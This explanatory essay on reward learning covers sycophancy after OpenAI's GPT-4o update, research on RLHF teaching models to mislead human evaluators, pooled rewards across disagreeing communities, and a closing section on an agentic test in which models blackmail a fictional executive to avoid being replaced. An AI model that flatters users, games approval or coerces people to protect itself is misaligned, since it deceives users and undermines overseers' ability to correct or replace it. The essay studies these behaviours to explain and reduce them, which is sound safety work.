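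OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company trusted the evaluations and A/B test over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

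The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training. One of its standard measures was the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just trained the model to improve. A good result showed that the training had worked, but it was weak evidence that the ratings were a sensible target.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, including deception and personality issues, even when the evidence is only qualitative and A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early testing phase that users could opt into. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

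### What raters can check

Approval is a good proxy for correctness when the person giving it can tell whether an answer is right and doesn't mind which answer wins. Someone comparing two summaries of a Reddit post can read the post in a minute and has no stake in which summary is better. But a user who asks whether to leave a job or confront a relative often can't check the advice, usually hopes for a particular answer, and may learn how good the advice was only months after rating it. Sycophancy can also build up over a long conversation, while a rater typically judges one exchange.

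OpenAI wrote that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had even a year earlier, and that the company had not made this use a primary focus.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much rater bias is enough to make a reward model favour agreement with a user's false belief. For a prompt that states such a belief, they consider every pair of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each pair, they convert the share of people who would choose the agreeing answer to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the share who would choose the correction. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices correctly, the reward model will favour agreement on average exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

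The reward can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons, because one excellent correction can outweigh many mediocre ones. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 55% of the time against each of nine corrections and 5% of the time against a tenth, very persuasive one. Its log-odds of winning are 0.20 in each of the first nine pairs and −2.94 in the last, so the average is −0.11 and the reward favours correction.

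But if the bias does favour agreement, even a slight one can have a large effect. If 55% of people prefer the agreeing answer in every comparison, the reward gap is 0.2. At λ = 0.05, the exact solution to the RLHF problem then multiplies the odds of agreement by 55. If 10% of a model's answers endorsed the false belief before training, 86% would do so afterwards. If only 0.1% did before training, the share would rise to 5%, so a model that rarely makes a mistake is partly protected from a reward that favours it.

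Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions. A rater who shares the user's misconception will mistake agreement for accuracy, and this is always the case when the user is the rater. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings from users are a riskier source of reward than the judgements of independent raters.

### Preference data that favour agreement

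Evidence for this kind of bias predates the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised a text more when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when users questioned its answers. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

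To test whether people's choices encouraged this, the researchers analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 label how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of choosing a reply by more than about 6 percentage points, but by Shapira's calculation, a shift of 5 points can be enough.

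They then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison is lopsided, because the bare correction gave no explanation, and the researchers had chosen the persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts for its high score under a related reward model. When the correction explained the error, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also preferred truthful replies less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

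Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies made an older Claude model less likely to repeat users' mistakes, but Claude 2 became more likely to repeat them during reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before that training began.

### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how such training affects the people who check a model's work. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience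 had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code. For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether the model had written them before or after the training.

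| Task and reward | Change in approval | True accuracy | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | Little or no gain | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | About 52% → 50% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | Little or no gain | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

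Approval rose in every case while accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than right. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training than before, so they weren't being careless. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, and its programs were harder to read. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the official ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled evaluators far less.

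Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the original paper's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which left too little information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. Training therefore rewarded the policy for being persuasive and gave it no way to learn to be correct.

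Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full passages and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they again shortened the policy's passages and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and its reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retest the task-specific reward model. They found that the software had truncated about a third of the programming prompts, but they would be surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

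Wen and colleagues replied, in a note in the LessWrong version of the critique, that they had deliberately withheld the passage because real raters don't have time to check long documents. They added that many training frameworks truncate text.

The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces these results, because a developer would normally give both models the text. It leaves a narrower finding about rewards that contain no information on correctness. Training against such a reward makes answers sound more convincing, which is all the reward measures, and real evaluators then make more mistakes even with the passage available. Many questions that people ask a chatbot have no passage for a rater to consult.

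### Has sycophancy fallen?

Sycophancy has nearly disappeared on the tests from 2023. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran SycophancyEval, the test set Sharma and colleagues released, on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano. Almost all the rates were at or near zero, and the paper concluded that the tests had become too easy to distinguish recent models. But Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's framing half the time on ten personal disputes in which the user was at fault. That sample is tiny, but larger studies of longer conversations also find plenty of sycophancy.

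In *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues had a language model play a mistaken user who never gives in and makes a new argument on each turn. Some conversations began with a question that assumed something false, others with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. The model being tested "collapsed" if it asserted the false assumption without qualification.

| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
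|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

GPT-5.6 Terra would have scored perfectly on stereotypes in a five-turn test. Few real users are this persistent, so the rates probably overstate how often the models collapse in everyday use. The rates also include the 2% to 8% of false-fact conversations in which a model never gave the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, but a human annotator agreed with 88% of its verdicts.

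Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In one conversation about whether traffic lights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek's reasoning included a description of agreement as a lie and a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

Pressure within a single prompt can also make a model less critical. In *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), researchers asked models for advice on dementia care and scored from 0 to 7 how critically each discussed a proposed intervention. As the researchers pressed harder for support, GPT-5's score fell from 7.0 to 4.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.2 to 3.2 and Mistral Large's from 6.0 to 0.2. Mistral Large supported the plan without mentioning that it risked deceiving patients, an omission a worried relative might easily miss.

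Newer versions are not always less sycophantic. Anthropic's own audits, as reported in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly less sycophantic than Opus 5 at 1.77. Google's Gemini models became more sycophantic and then improved, with average scores in *The Granularity Gap* (2026) of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the ChatGPT interface but still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn. When the same researchers tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's API, the results were the reverse of those from two months earlier, so small differences between versions may not last.

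These scores are hard to compare because they measure different things. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) counted five ways of measuring sycophancy and found that researchers were not checking whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

Sycophantic advice can also be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger. Some consulted a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, participants with opposite leanings made more similar choices if they had used the chatbot than if they had not, apparently because it also gave them information. Beforehand, 82% of surveyed experts had predicted that the chatbot would make participants' choices less similar.

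### Raters, user feedback or too much optimisation

Sycophancy partly arises before preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, from the initial text predictor to the released assistant. Even the initial models moved towards a wrong answer that someone had suggested in the prompt, and moved further if that person was a professor. But they mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Assistants backed down much more often, even after only supervised training on example answers. Preference training then made backing down less common in the Tülu 3 family and more common in the OLMo 2 family.

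Biased raters contribute to sycophancy, but they can't be the whole explanation. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers that agreed with a user's mistake and answers that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the prompts containing a mistake, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of many answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Stronger optimisation therefore favoured whichever kind of answer already had the higher average score. In theory, it can also increase agreement where corrections score higher on average, if a few agreeing answers have extremely high scores.

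The added user signal seems the most likely cause of the problem with the April update, since it was new and earlier updates had not caused the same problem. Conlon and Schwardmann's results complicate this explanation, because participants found their chatbot less useful and enjoyed it less when it was made much more sycophantic than typical commercial models. People may like some agreement but tire of a lot of it. People who choose to click a thumbs-up button may also differ from people paid to rate every conversation.

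OpenAI's account combines two explanations that call for different fixes. Either the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rewarded agreement, or the new reward signals weakened the influence of the primary signal, which had discouraged it. Retraining the earlier model without the ratings would not distinguish these explanations, because it would also restore the primary signal's share of the reward. A better test would replace the ratings with random ones of equal weight. If sycophancy still rose, the primary signal's weakened influence would be the cause.

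OpenAI could test the effect of optimisation strength by comparing versions saved at the same KL divergence under the old and new rewards. If the old reward produced equally sycophantic models once training had gone far enough, the update's main fault was too much optimisation. OpenAI could test for rater bias without training any models by having independent raters and the people who wrote the prompts judge the same answers, and giving some of these judges time and tools to check the facts. Neither of OpenAI's statements reports any of these comparisons, so the case shows that a product's reward can drift towards flattery, but not how much each change contributed.

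### Whether this is reward hacking

Whether the update counts as reward hacking under Wang and colleagues' definition depends on what the true reward was. If OpenAI had wanted only immediate approval, the updated model would have behaved as intended. But the company's published principles for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, and by that standard the model earned reward for behavior OpenAI didn't want. It could do this without exploiting a loophole or reasoning about its grader.

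Sycophancy needs a different remedy from ordinary overoptimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward model predicted the gold model's preferences imperfectly, and more labels improved it. But a reward model that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would still have rewarded flattery, and more thumbs-up data would only have made it do so more consistently. Developers have to change the feedback itself, for example by asking people again weeks later or by having someone check the facts first.

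Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common than before. If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correction, the penalty is 0.2. The penalty leaves any earlier sycophancy in place, and it requires a detector that can recognise both the user's belief and subtle endorsement of it. A policy trained against that detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

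## One reward model for communities that approve of different things

Almost any group of raters can reward flattery, but groups also disagree about what a good answer is. On some programming forums, a reply like "This is wrong, read the manual" is normal, while on others it breaks the rules. If a company trains one reward model on raters from both kinds of forum, its scores can match what most of the raters prefer and still be wrong for most people on a particular forum.

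### Averaging, then optimising

Suppose 70% of the raters belong to group A, which prefers a blunt answer to a gentle one 90% of the time. The other 30% belong to group B, which prefers the blunt answer only 20% of the time. The data don't record anyone's group, so the reward model learns from the overall share of choices that favour the blunt answer:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that share gives the blunt answer a reward advantage of log(0.69/0.31), or about 0.80. Fitting the groups separately would give an advantage of 2.20 for A and −1.39 for B, so the pooled reward is too weak for A and has the wrong sign for B. It predicts 69% of all choices correctly, which looks normal for a reward model, but that figure combines 90% of A's choices with 20% of B's. A reward model given each rater's group could predict 87%.

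Training against this reward makes things worse for B. The table assumes that the starting model gives the two answers equally often and that training reaches the exact solution for each KL penalty weight λ. The last two columns show how often each group gets the answer it would have chosen.

| λ | Blunt answers | Group A gets its choice | Group B gets its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
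| 1 | 69% | 65% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 77% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 89% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 90% | 20% |

At λ = 1 the policy reproduces the pooled 69%, and averaging has already left B worse off than before training. The rest of B's decline comes from optimisation, which nearly eliminates the gentle answer even though 31% of choices favoured it.

Each problem can exist without the other. A separate reward for B would fix the averaging. But at λ = 0.1, B's forum would then get almost only gentle answers, even though a fifth of its choices favour blunt ones.

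Making the sample more representative by recruiting more raters from B doesn't remove the conflict either, though it can change which group loses out. The pooled reward favours the blunt answer until B makes up 57% of the raters, then favours the other answer. At λ = 0.1, the policy is blunt 88% of the time if B makes up half the raters and 10% of the time at 65%.

### What a pooled reward measures

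In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as the rater's group or the instructions the rater received. They prove that a reward model fitted to data with hidden context ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options comes up equally often.

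In the best Bradley–Terry fit, each option's predicted win rates against the others add up to the same total as its actual win rates. Raising an option's score raises all its predicted win rates, so an option that wins more often overall must have a higher score.

The Borda count can pick an option that doesn't have the highest average welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which three options have these values for three groups of people.

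| | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

X has by far the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to Y. But Y beats Z 90% of the time, while X beats Z only 60% of the time, so Y has the higher Borda count. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices gives scores of about 1.17 for Y, 1.03 for X and 0 for Z. If the policy starts out giving each option equally often, training at λ = 0.1 leads it to give Y 81% of the time. This lowers the average value people get from 3.6 to 3.4.

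Without Z in the data, the reward model would score X higher than Y. The result therefore depends on which answers developers offer for comparison, including answers that hardly anyone wants. Raters who prefer X also have a reason to lie. If a group of them, slightly more than 10% of all raters, falsely chose Z over Y, X would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained on pooled preferences still ranks options by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which protects the majority from a small group with very strong views but can hurt people with a lot at stake. In another of their examples, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US, because most of its users have high incomes and prefer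 to read about other things.

No method can recover average value from comparisons alone. Suppose half of all people value an option at 3 and the other half value it at −1, while everyone values the alternative at 0. Half of them would choose the option, and its average value is 1. If the values were 1 and −3 instead, half would still choose it, but its average value would be −1.

### Scoring answers with a range of values

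The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is for the reward model to output a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. In one version it gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts choices with

P(a person chooses A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If raters disagree about an answer, the model can fit their choices by giving that answer a large σ. This spread represents disagreement, so it need not shrink as the data grow.

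The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the pairs by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer indicated which standard applied. The text explained 89% of the variation in value with helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone and 53% with both, so the method detected the mixture without any information about it.

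Developers can also use the spread to be cautious by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. The researchers tested this on jailbreak prompts by counting how often a reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label made this mistake on 25.1% of prompts, compared with 13.4% for a cautious version that spread its predictions over ten possible values. The cautious version was only slightly less accurate on helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

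That is a good result for a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but caution is less suitable for disagreements between communities. In the example with three options, the cautious choice would be Z, because its worst value is 2, compared with 1 for Y and 0 for X, but Z has the lowest average. The spread also doesn't identify who dislikes an answer, so it could mark the blunt reply as divisive without showing which forum should get it.

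### Differences between countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on how much the choice of raters matters. It contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 participants and 21 language models. Participants chose the subjects, including ones that people in their country disagree about. Up to four models answered each opening question, and participants rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 100 without seeing the numbers.

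The models' ranking depended on where the raters came from. Compared with the overall ranking, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters fell seven places among participants in Asia, while a Mistral model of the same size rose seven places among those in Africa. Topics also varied between groups, so differences in taste may not explain all of this. But people still preferred different answers to near-identical questions, such as whether God exists.

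The team then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Choosers from a single demographic group tended to pick models that suited people outside the group less well. In the US sample, choices by a panel of 100 white people led to higher average ratings across the whole population than choices by a representative panel of 100, but non-white participants were worse off. The most popular model was people's top choice only 45% of the time, usually against three others. The models differed in ability as well as style, and all the participants spoke English, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a single reward model would lose by pooling their preferences.

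Recruiting diverse raters is not enough if all the answers they see are alike. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to everyday requests. Three of the four were written to differ on one dimension of values, such as traditional versus secular or security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose English answers were almost all secular and focused on self-expression. These answers covered only 41% of the human preference scores.

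Preference datasets usually sample their candidate answers from models like these. Only 15% of sets of four such answers included one with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. If someone grieving wants an answer that draws on their faith and all four candidates are secular, their choice can't show that preference.

Zhang and colleagues raised those figures to 60% and 53% by asking one model to write four answers that represent diverse values. They also tried to train models towards each kind of value, using PRISM's questions and four common methods. Models fine-tuned on the original answers from 21 models did little better than chance against the untrained ones, while those fine-tuned on the more varied answers won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the test shows that varied answers make a preference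 learnable, but not that people from those communities would like the trained models.

The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can directly measure disagreement about the same answers. In PRISM, only one person judged each prompt.

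### Differences between Reddit communities

Reddit is closer to the example of the two forums, because its communities, called subreddits, each have their own rules and vote on comments. For *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected more than a million preference pairs from 187 subreddits about science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. They counted one comment as preferred over another if it was posted later, and so had less time to collect votes, but still received at least twice as many upvotes.

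Giving a reward model the name of the subreddit a question came from improved its accuracy surprisingly little. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 64.5% on gender and sexuality, from 63.4% to 64.2% on politics, and from 66.1% to 66.2% on science. In the example with groups A and B, the same kind of information would have added 18 points.

Communities may agree about most answers, but the test probably understates their differences, because members of the same subreddit wrote both comments in each pair for that audience. The question often indicates the community as well. Kumar and colleagues found that adding the subreddit's name helped less when a classifier could already guess it from the question.

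The effect on a policy was clearer. The researchers used DPO to train models with and without the subreddit's name, and GPT-4 judged which model's answer would get more upvotes there. It picked the answer from the model trained with the name 55% of the time on gender and sexuality, 60% on politics and 62% on history. Giving that model the name of a random subreddit on the same theme made its answers worse, most of all in politics, where they won 41% of comparisons with answers written for the correct subreddit.

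Human judges also favoured the model given information about the community, by 46.5% to 37.1%, and the rest were ties. On r/Conservative the margin was 50.6% to 27.6%. But many judges weren't regular members of the subreddits, and agreement among the judges was only moderate.

Recognising what a community likes is still hard for models that have not been trained on its votes. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) gave 17 language models a description of a subreddit, a post and about four comments, and asked which comment the community preferred. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. GPT-4o and Grok-4 scored slightly lower. The score is only a rough measure of how well a model understands a community's values, because people also upvote comments for being funny or well timed, and all these models are old by late 2026.

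### Groups that models predict poorly

Reward models match some groups better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys and treated their scores for the options as a distribution of opinions. The overall match with the public varied a lot between reward models, but the order of demographic groups from best to worst matched was similar. The average rank correlation between reward models was 0.67 overall and 0.91 for income groups. Adding instructions to the prompt did not reliably steer the reward models towards a chosen group.

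It is less clear which groups lose out. Elle found that reward models most closely matched people from the American South who had less formal education. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a 2026 review, cites earlier work that found nearly the opposite in language models, whose opinions after RLHF had moved towards those of liberal, richer and more educated people. The measurement may explain part of the difference. A reward model that gives several options similar scores has a flat distribution, which matches a divided group better than a group that mostly agrees. Groups with strong political views did match poorly in Elle's data.

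Models seem to predict the judgements of people with unusual opinions less accurately, even when they try to predict each person separately. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested methods that predict how individual annotators will judge a text. The methods did better for people who agreed more with other annotators, but not significantly better for people who had supplied more judgements. Lin and Wei also found lower accuracy on subreddits with fewer subscribers.

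Having many annotators from a group doesn't guarantee a good match either. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared content-moderation models with the ten largest demographic groups in its annotator pool. On three of the four datasets used to profile them, the models consistently matched men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa worst. On the fourth, the pattern varied between models.

Better training can narrow these gaps. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak et al., 2026) weighted the preferences of cultural subcommunities so that none dominated. Its reward models for minority groups gained up to 7 points over the baseline in tests on PRISM and an international opinion dataset covering seven countries.

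### One answer, several answers or local rewards

Pluralistic alignment is researchers' term for attempts to serve people who disagree. One approach is to present the range of reasonable views in a single answer, which works well for a question like whether a country should allow euthanasia. This doesn't help with tone, since a reply can't be both blunt and gentle. Readers who want a recommendation may also find a survey of opinions useless.

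Another approach is to match the population's spread of opinion. For groups A and B, that means giving the blunt answer 69% of the time, which the exact solution does at λ = 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes weaker optimisation of this kind as a way to stop a policy from amplifying the majority's preference. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) estimates the spread without retraining, by having a language model answer as several personas from each demographic group and combining the results. Matching the spread suits a model that predicts surveys better than one that answers users on a forum, where each user gets one answer and a member of B would still get the blunt one more than two-thirds of the time.

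The case for local adaptation is strongest where one answer has to suit one audience. No shared mix of blunt and gentle answers can give both A and B what they prefer more than half the time. Separate policies could match 90% of A's choices and 80% of B's. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly argues, about products, that there is a limit to how pluralistic a single model can be.

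Developers can adapt a reward to different communities by training a separate reward model for each, giving a shared model the community's name as input, or fitting a model to local norms. *CRISP* (2026), for instance, trains a reward model for social situations with implicit cultural norms, then uses it to train a policy. Personalised reward models estimate a reward for each user. They usually assume that each user's reward is a different mixture of a few shared components, such as bluntness or detail, so a handful of choices is enough to estimate a new user's mixture.

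Developers need less data if they know what to ask. Ten comparisons between blunt and gentle answers would correctly identify group B's preference 97% of the time. But a typical person made only 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, spread over many subjects. Small communities, which gain least from the pooled reward, also have the least data to train a replacement.

### When a community approves of falsehood or harm

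The main objection to local adaptation is that some communities approve of things that are false or harmful. A reward model fitted to a forum that rejects vaccines would score medical misinformation highly, and a language model trained with it would produce more misinformation. Kumar and colleagues warn that community-specific models could reinforce stereotypes and echo chambers, and could exclude members who disagree with their own community. They can't tell from their dataset how often that would happen, because Reddit publishes vote totals and not individual votes. Kirk and colleagues question whether all feedback is legitimate, since people may want things that are bad for them or for others.

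A shared reward model doesn't avoid this problem, because pooled raters approve of falsehoods too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorted choices by US raters in Community Alignment according to whether the user's claim was valid. When the claim was factually wrong, the reply that raters chose was more agreeable than the rejected one in 29.3% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.2%. On moral questions that turned on religion or personal values, the figures were 17.4% and 18.1%, which shows no clear preference for agreement. The samples were small (375 and 138 comparisons), and the pattern varied across other kinds of claim.

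A better reply is to let some things vary between communities and fix others everywhere. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the criticism of averaging everyone's preferences into one target, but argues for a non-negotiable minimum based on external benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that this minimum would rule out many preferences people actually have.

A factual floor has to be enforced strongly enough to survive optimisation. Suppose 80% of a forum's raters prefer a false answer to a true one, which gives the false answer a reward advantage of 1.39. If developers subtract 1 point for falsehood and train at λ = 0.1 from equal starting odds, the policy still gives the false answer 98% of the time. If they subtract 2 points, it gives the false answer 0.2% of the time. As with the penalty for sycophancy, the deduction has to outweigh the raters' preference,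 and here it must outweigh the strongest such preference in any community. It may therefore be safer to exclude answers that fail a factual check altogether.

Someone has to decide what belongs in the floor, and preference data alone can't settle it. Raters can split 60–40 because their tastes differ or because 40% of them believe a myth, and the reward model gets the same data either way. Giving raters time and sources to check the claims would help distinguish the two cases. If they then change their choices, the disagreement was at least partly about facts. If they still disagree about whether an answer should be blunt or gentle, there is no error to correct, and the forum's own preference is a reasonable guide.

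People seem to accept something like this division. In the PRISM survey, participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little variation. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, but these ratings varied widely.

Many disputes mix the two. Most users of the chatbot that left out Pell Grants preferred it that way, and every answer would have passed a factual check because the chatbot said nothing false. The floor would therefore also need a rule about what people must be told, and communities can reasonably disagree about that.

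## Assistants trained in chat and then used as agents

An assistant that runs an email account or a computer has to choose between actions that raters may never have compared. In chat, raters have at least compared replies, though raters from different communities may disagree about which is better. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in 2025, they could already act as agents, but almost all of their alignment training consisted of conversations.

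### Blackmail in a fictional company

In a test published that year, Anthropic gave each of 16 models the role of Alex, an AI that reads all of a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. In the main version, the instructions told Alex that its primary goal was to serve American interests. Alex could learn from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook and that a new executive, Kyle, would replace Alex later that day with a system that shared this outlook. The emails also showed that Kyle was having an affair.

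Nobody suggested blackmail, but the researchers wrote the emails to make every other option look hopeless. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and the chief executive and the board could not be reached. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some runs, and the researchers saw none when both were absent. Models generally preferred ethical options when they had them, so the rates don't measure how often an ordinary office assistant would resort to blackmail. But the results show that training a model to refuse harmful requests in chat did not reliably stop it from choosing a harmful action itself.

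### Three explanations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 behaved like this and how to prevent it. They considered three explanations. Alignment training might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour. Training for other skills might have taught habits that carried over into the dilemmas. Or alignment training might not have covered the dilemmas, so the model fell back on what it had learned from predicting text.

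They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Better alignment data removed most of the misbehaviour with the rest of the training unchanged, and more reinforcement learning reduced it further. If the rewards had been encouraging blackmail, additional training on those rewards should have made it more common.

The reinforcement learning result is better evidence about the cause than the remedy's success, because a remedy can work without revealing what caused the problem. But the researchers ran this training only in environments that target harmlessness. The result therefore counts against the idea that alignment training had rewarded the behaviour, and gives little evidence about whether training for other skills, such as coding, had contributed.

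### How a missing reward differs from a wrong one

The exact solution to the RLHF problem shows how a gap in coverage differs from reward hacking. Only differences in reward between actions change the policy, so if every action in some situation gets the same reward, training does not change the policy there. If the reward overrates a harmful action, however, training makes that action more likely.

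Suppose the reference policy takes a harmful action 22% of the time. The table compares two rewards. One gives the actions the same score, and the other scores the harmful action 0.1 too high.

| λ | Harmful actions when the reward doesn't distinguish | Harmful actions when the reward is wrong by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 43% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.02 | 22% | 98% |

Weaker optimisation would help where the reward is wrong, but not where chat training provided no reward for the model's actions as an agent. More labels on chat replies wouldn't help there either, unless what the model learned from them carried over to those actions.

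Some of the safety training done in chat carries over to agentic tasks, because a neural network doesn't learn each situation separately. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on a dilemma about sabotaging cancer research and changed only the name of the AI in the scenario. The model misbehaved less when the AI was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to a character called Claude.

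The researchers think that outside this character, the model treats the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. Pretraining text includes plenty of science fiction in which an AI turns on people.

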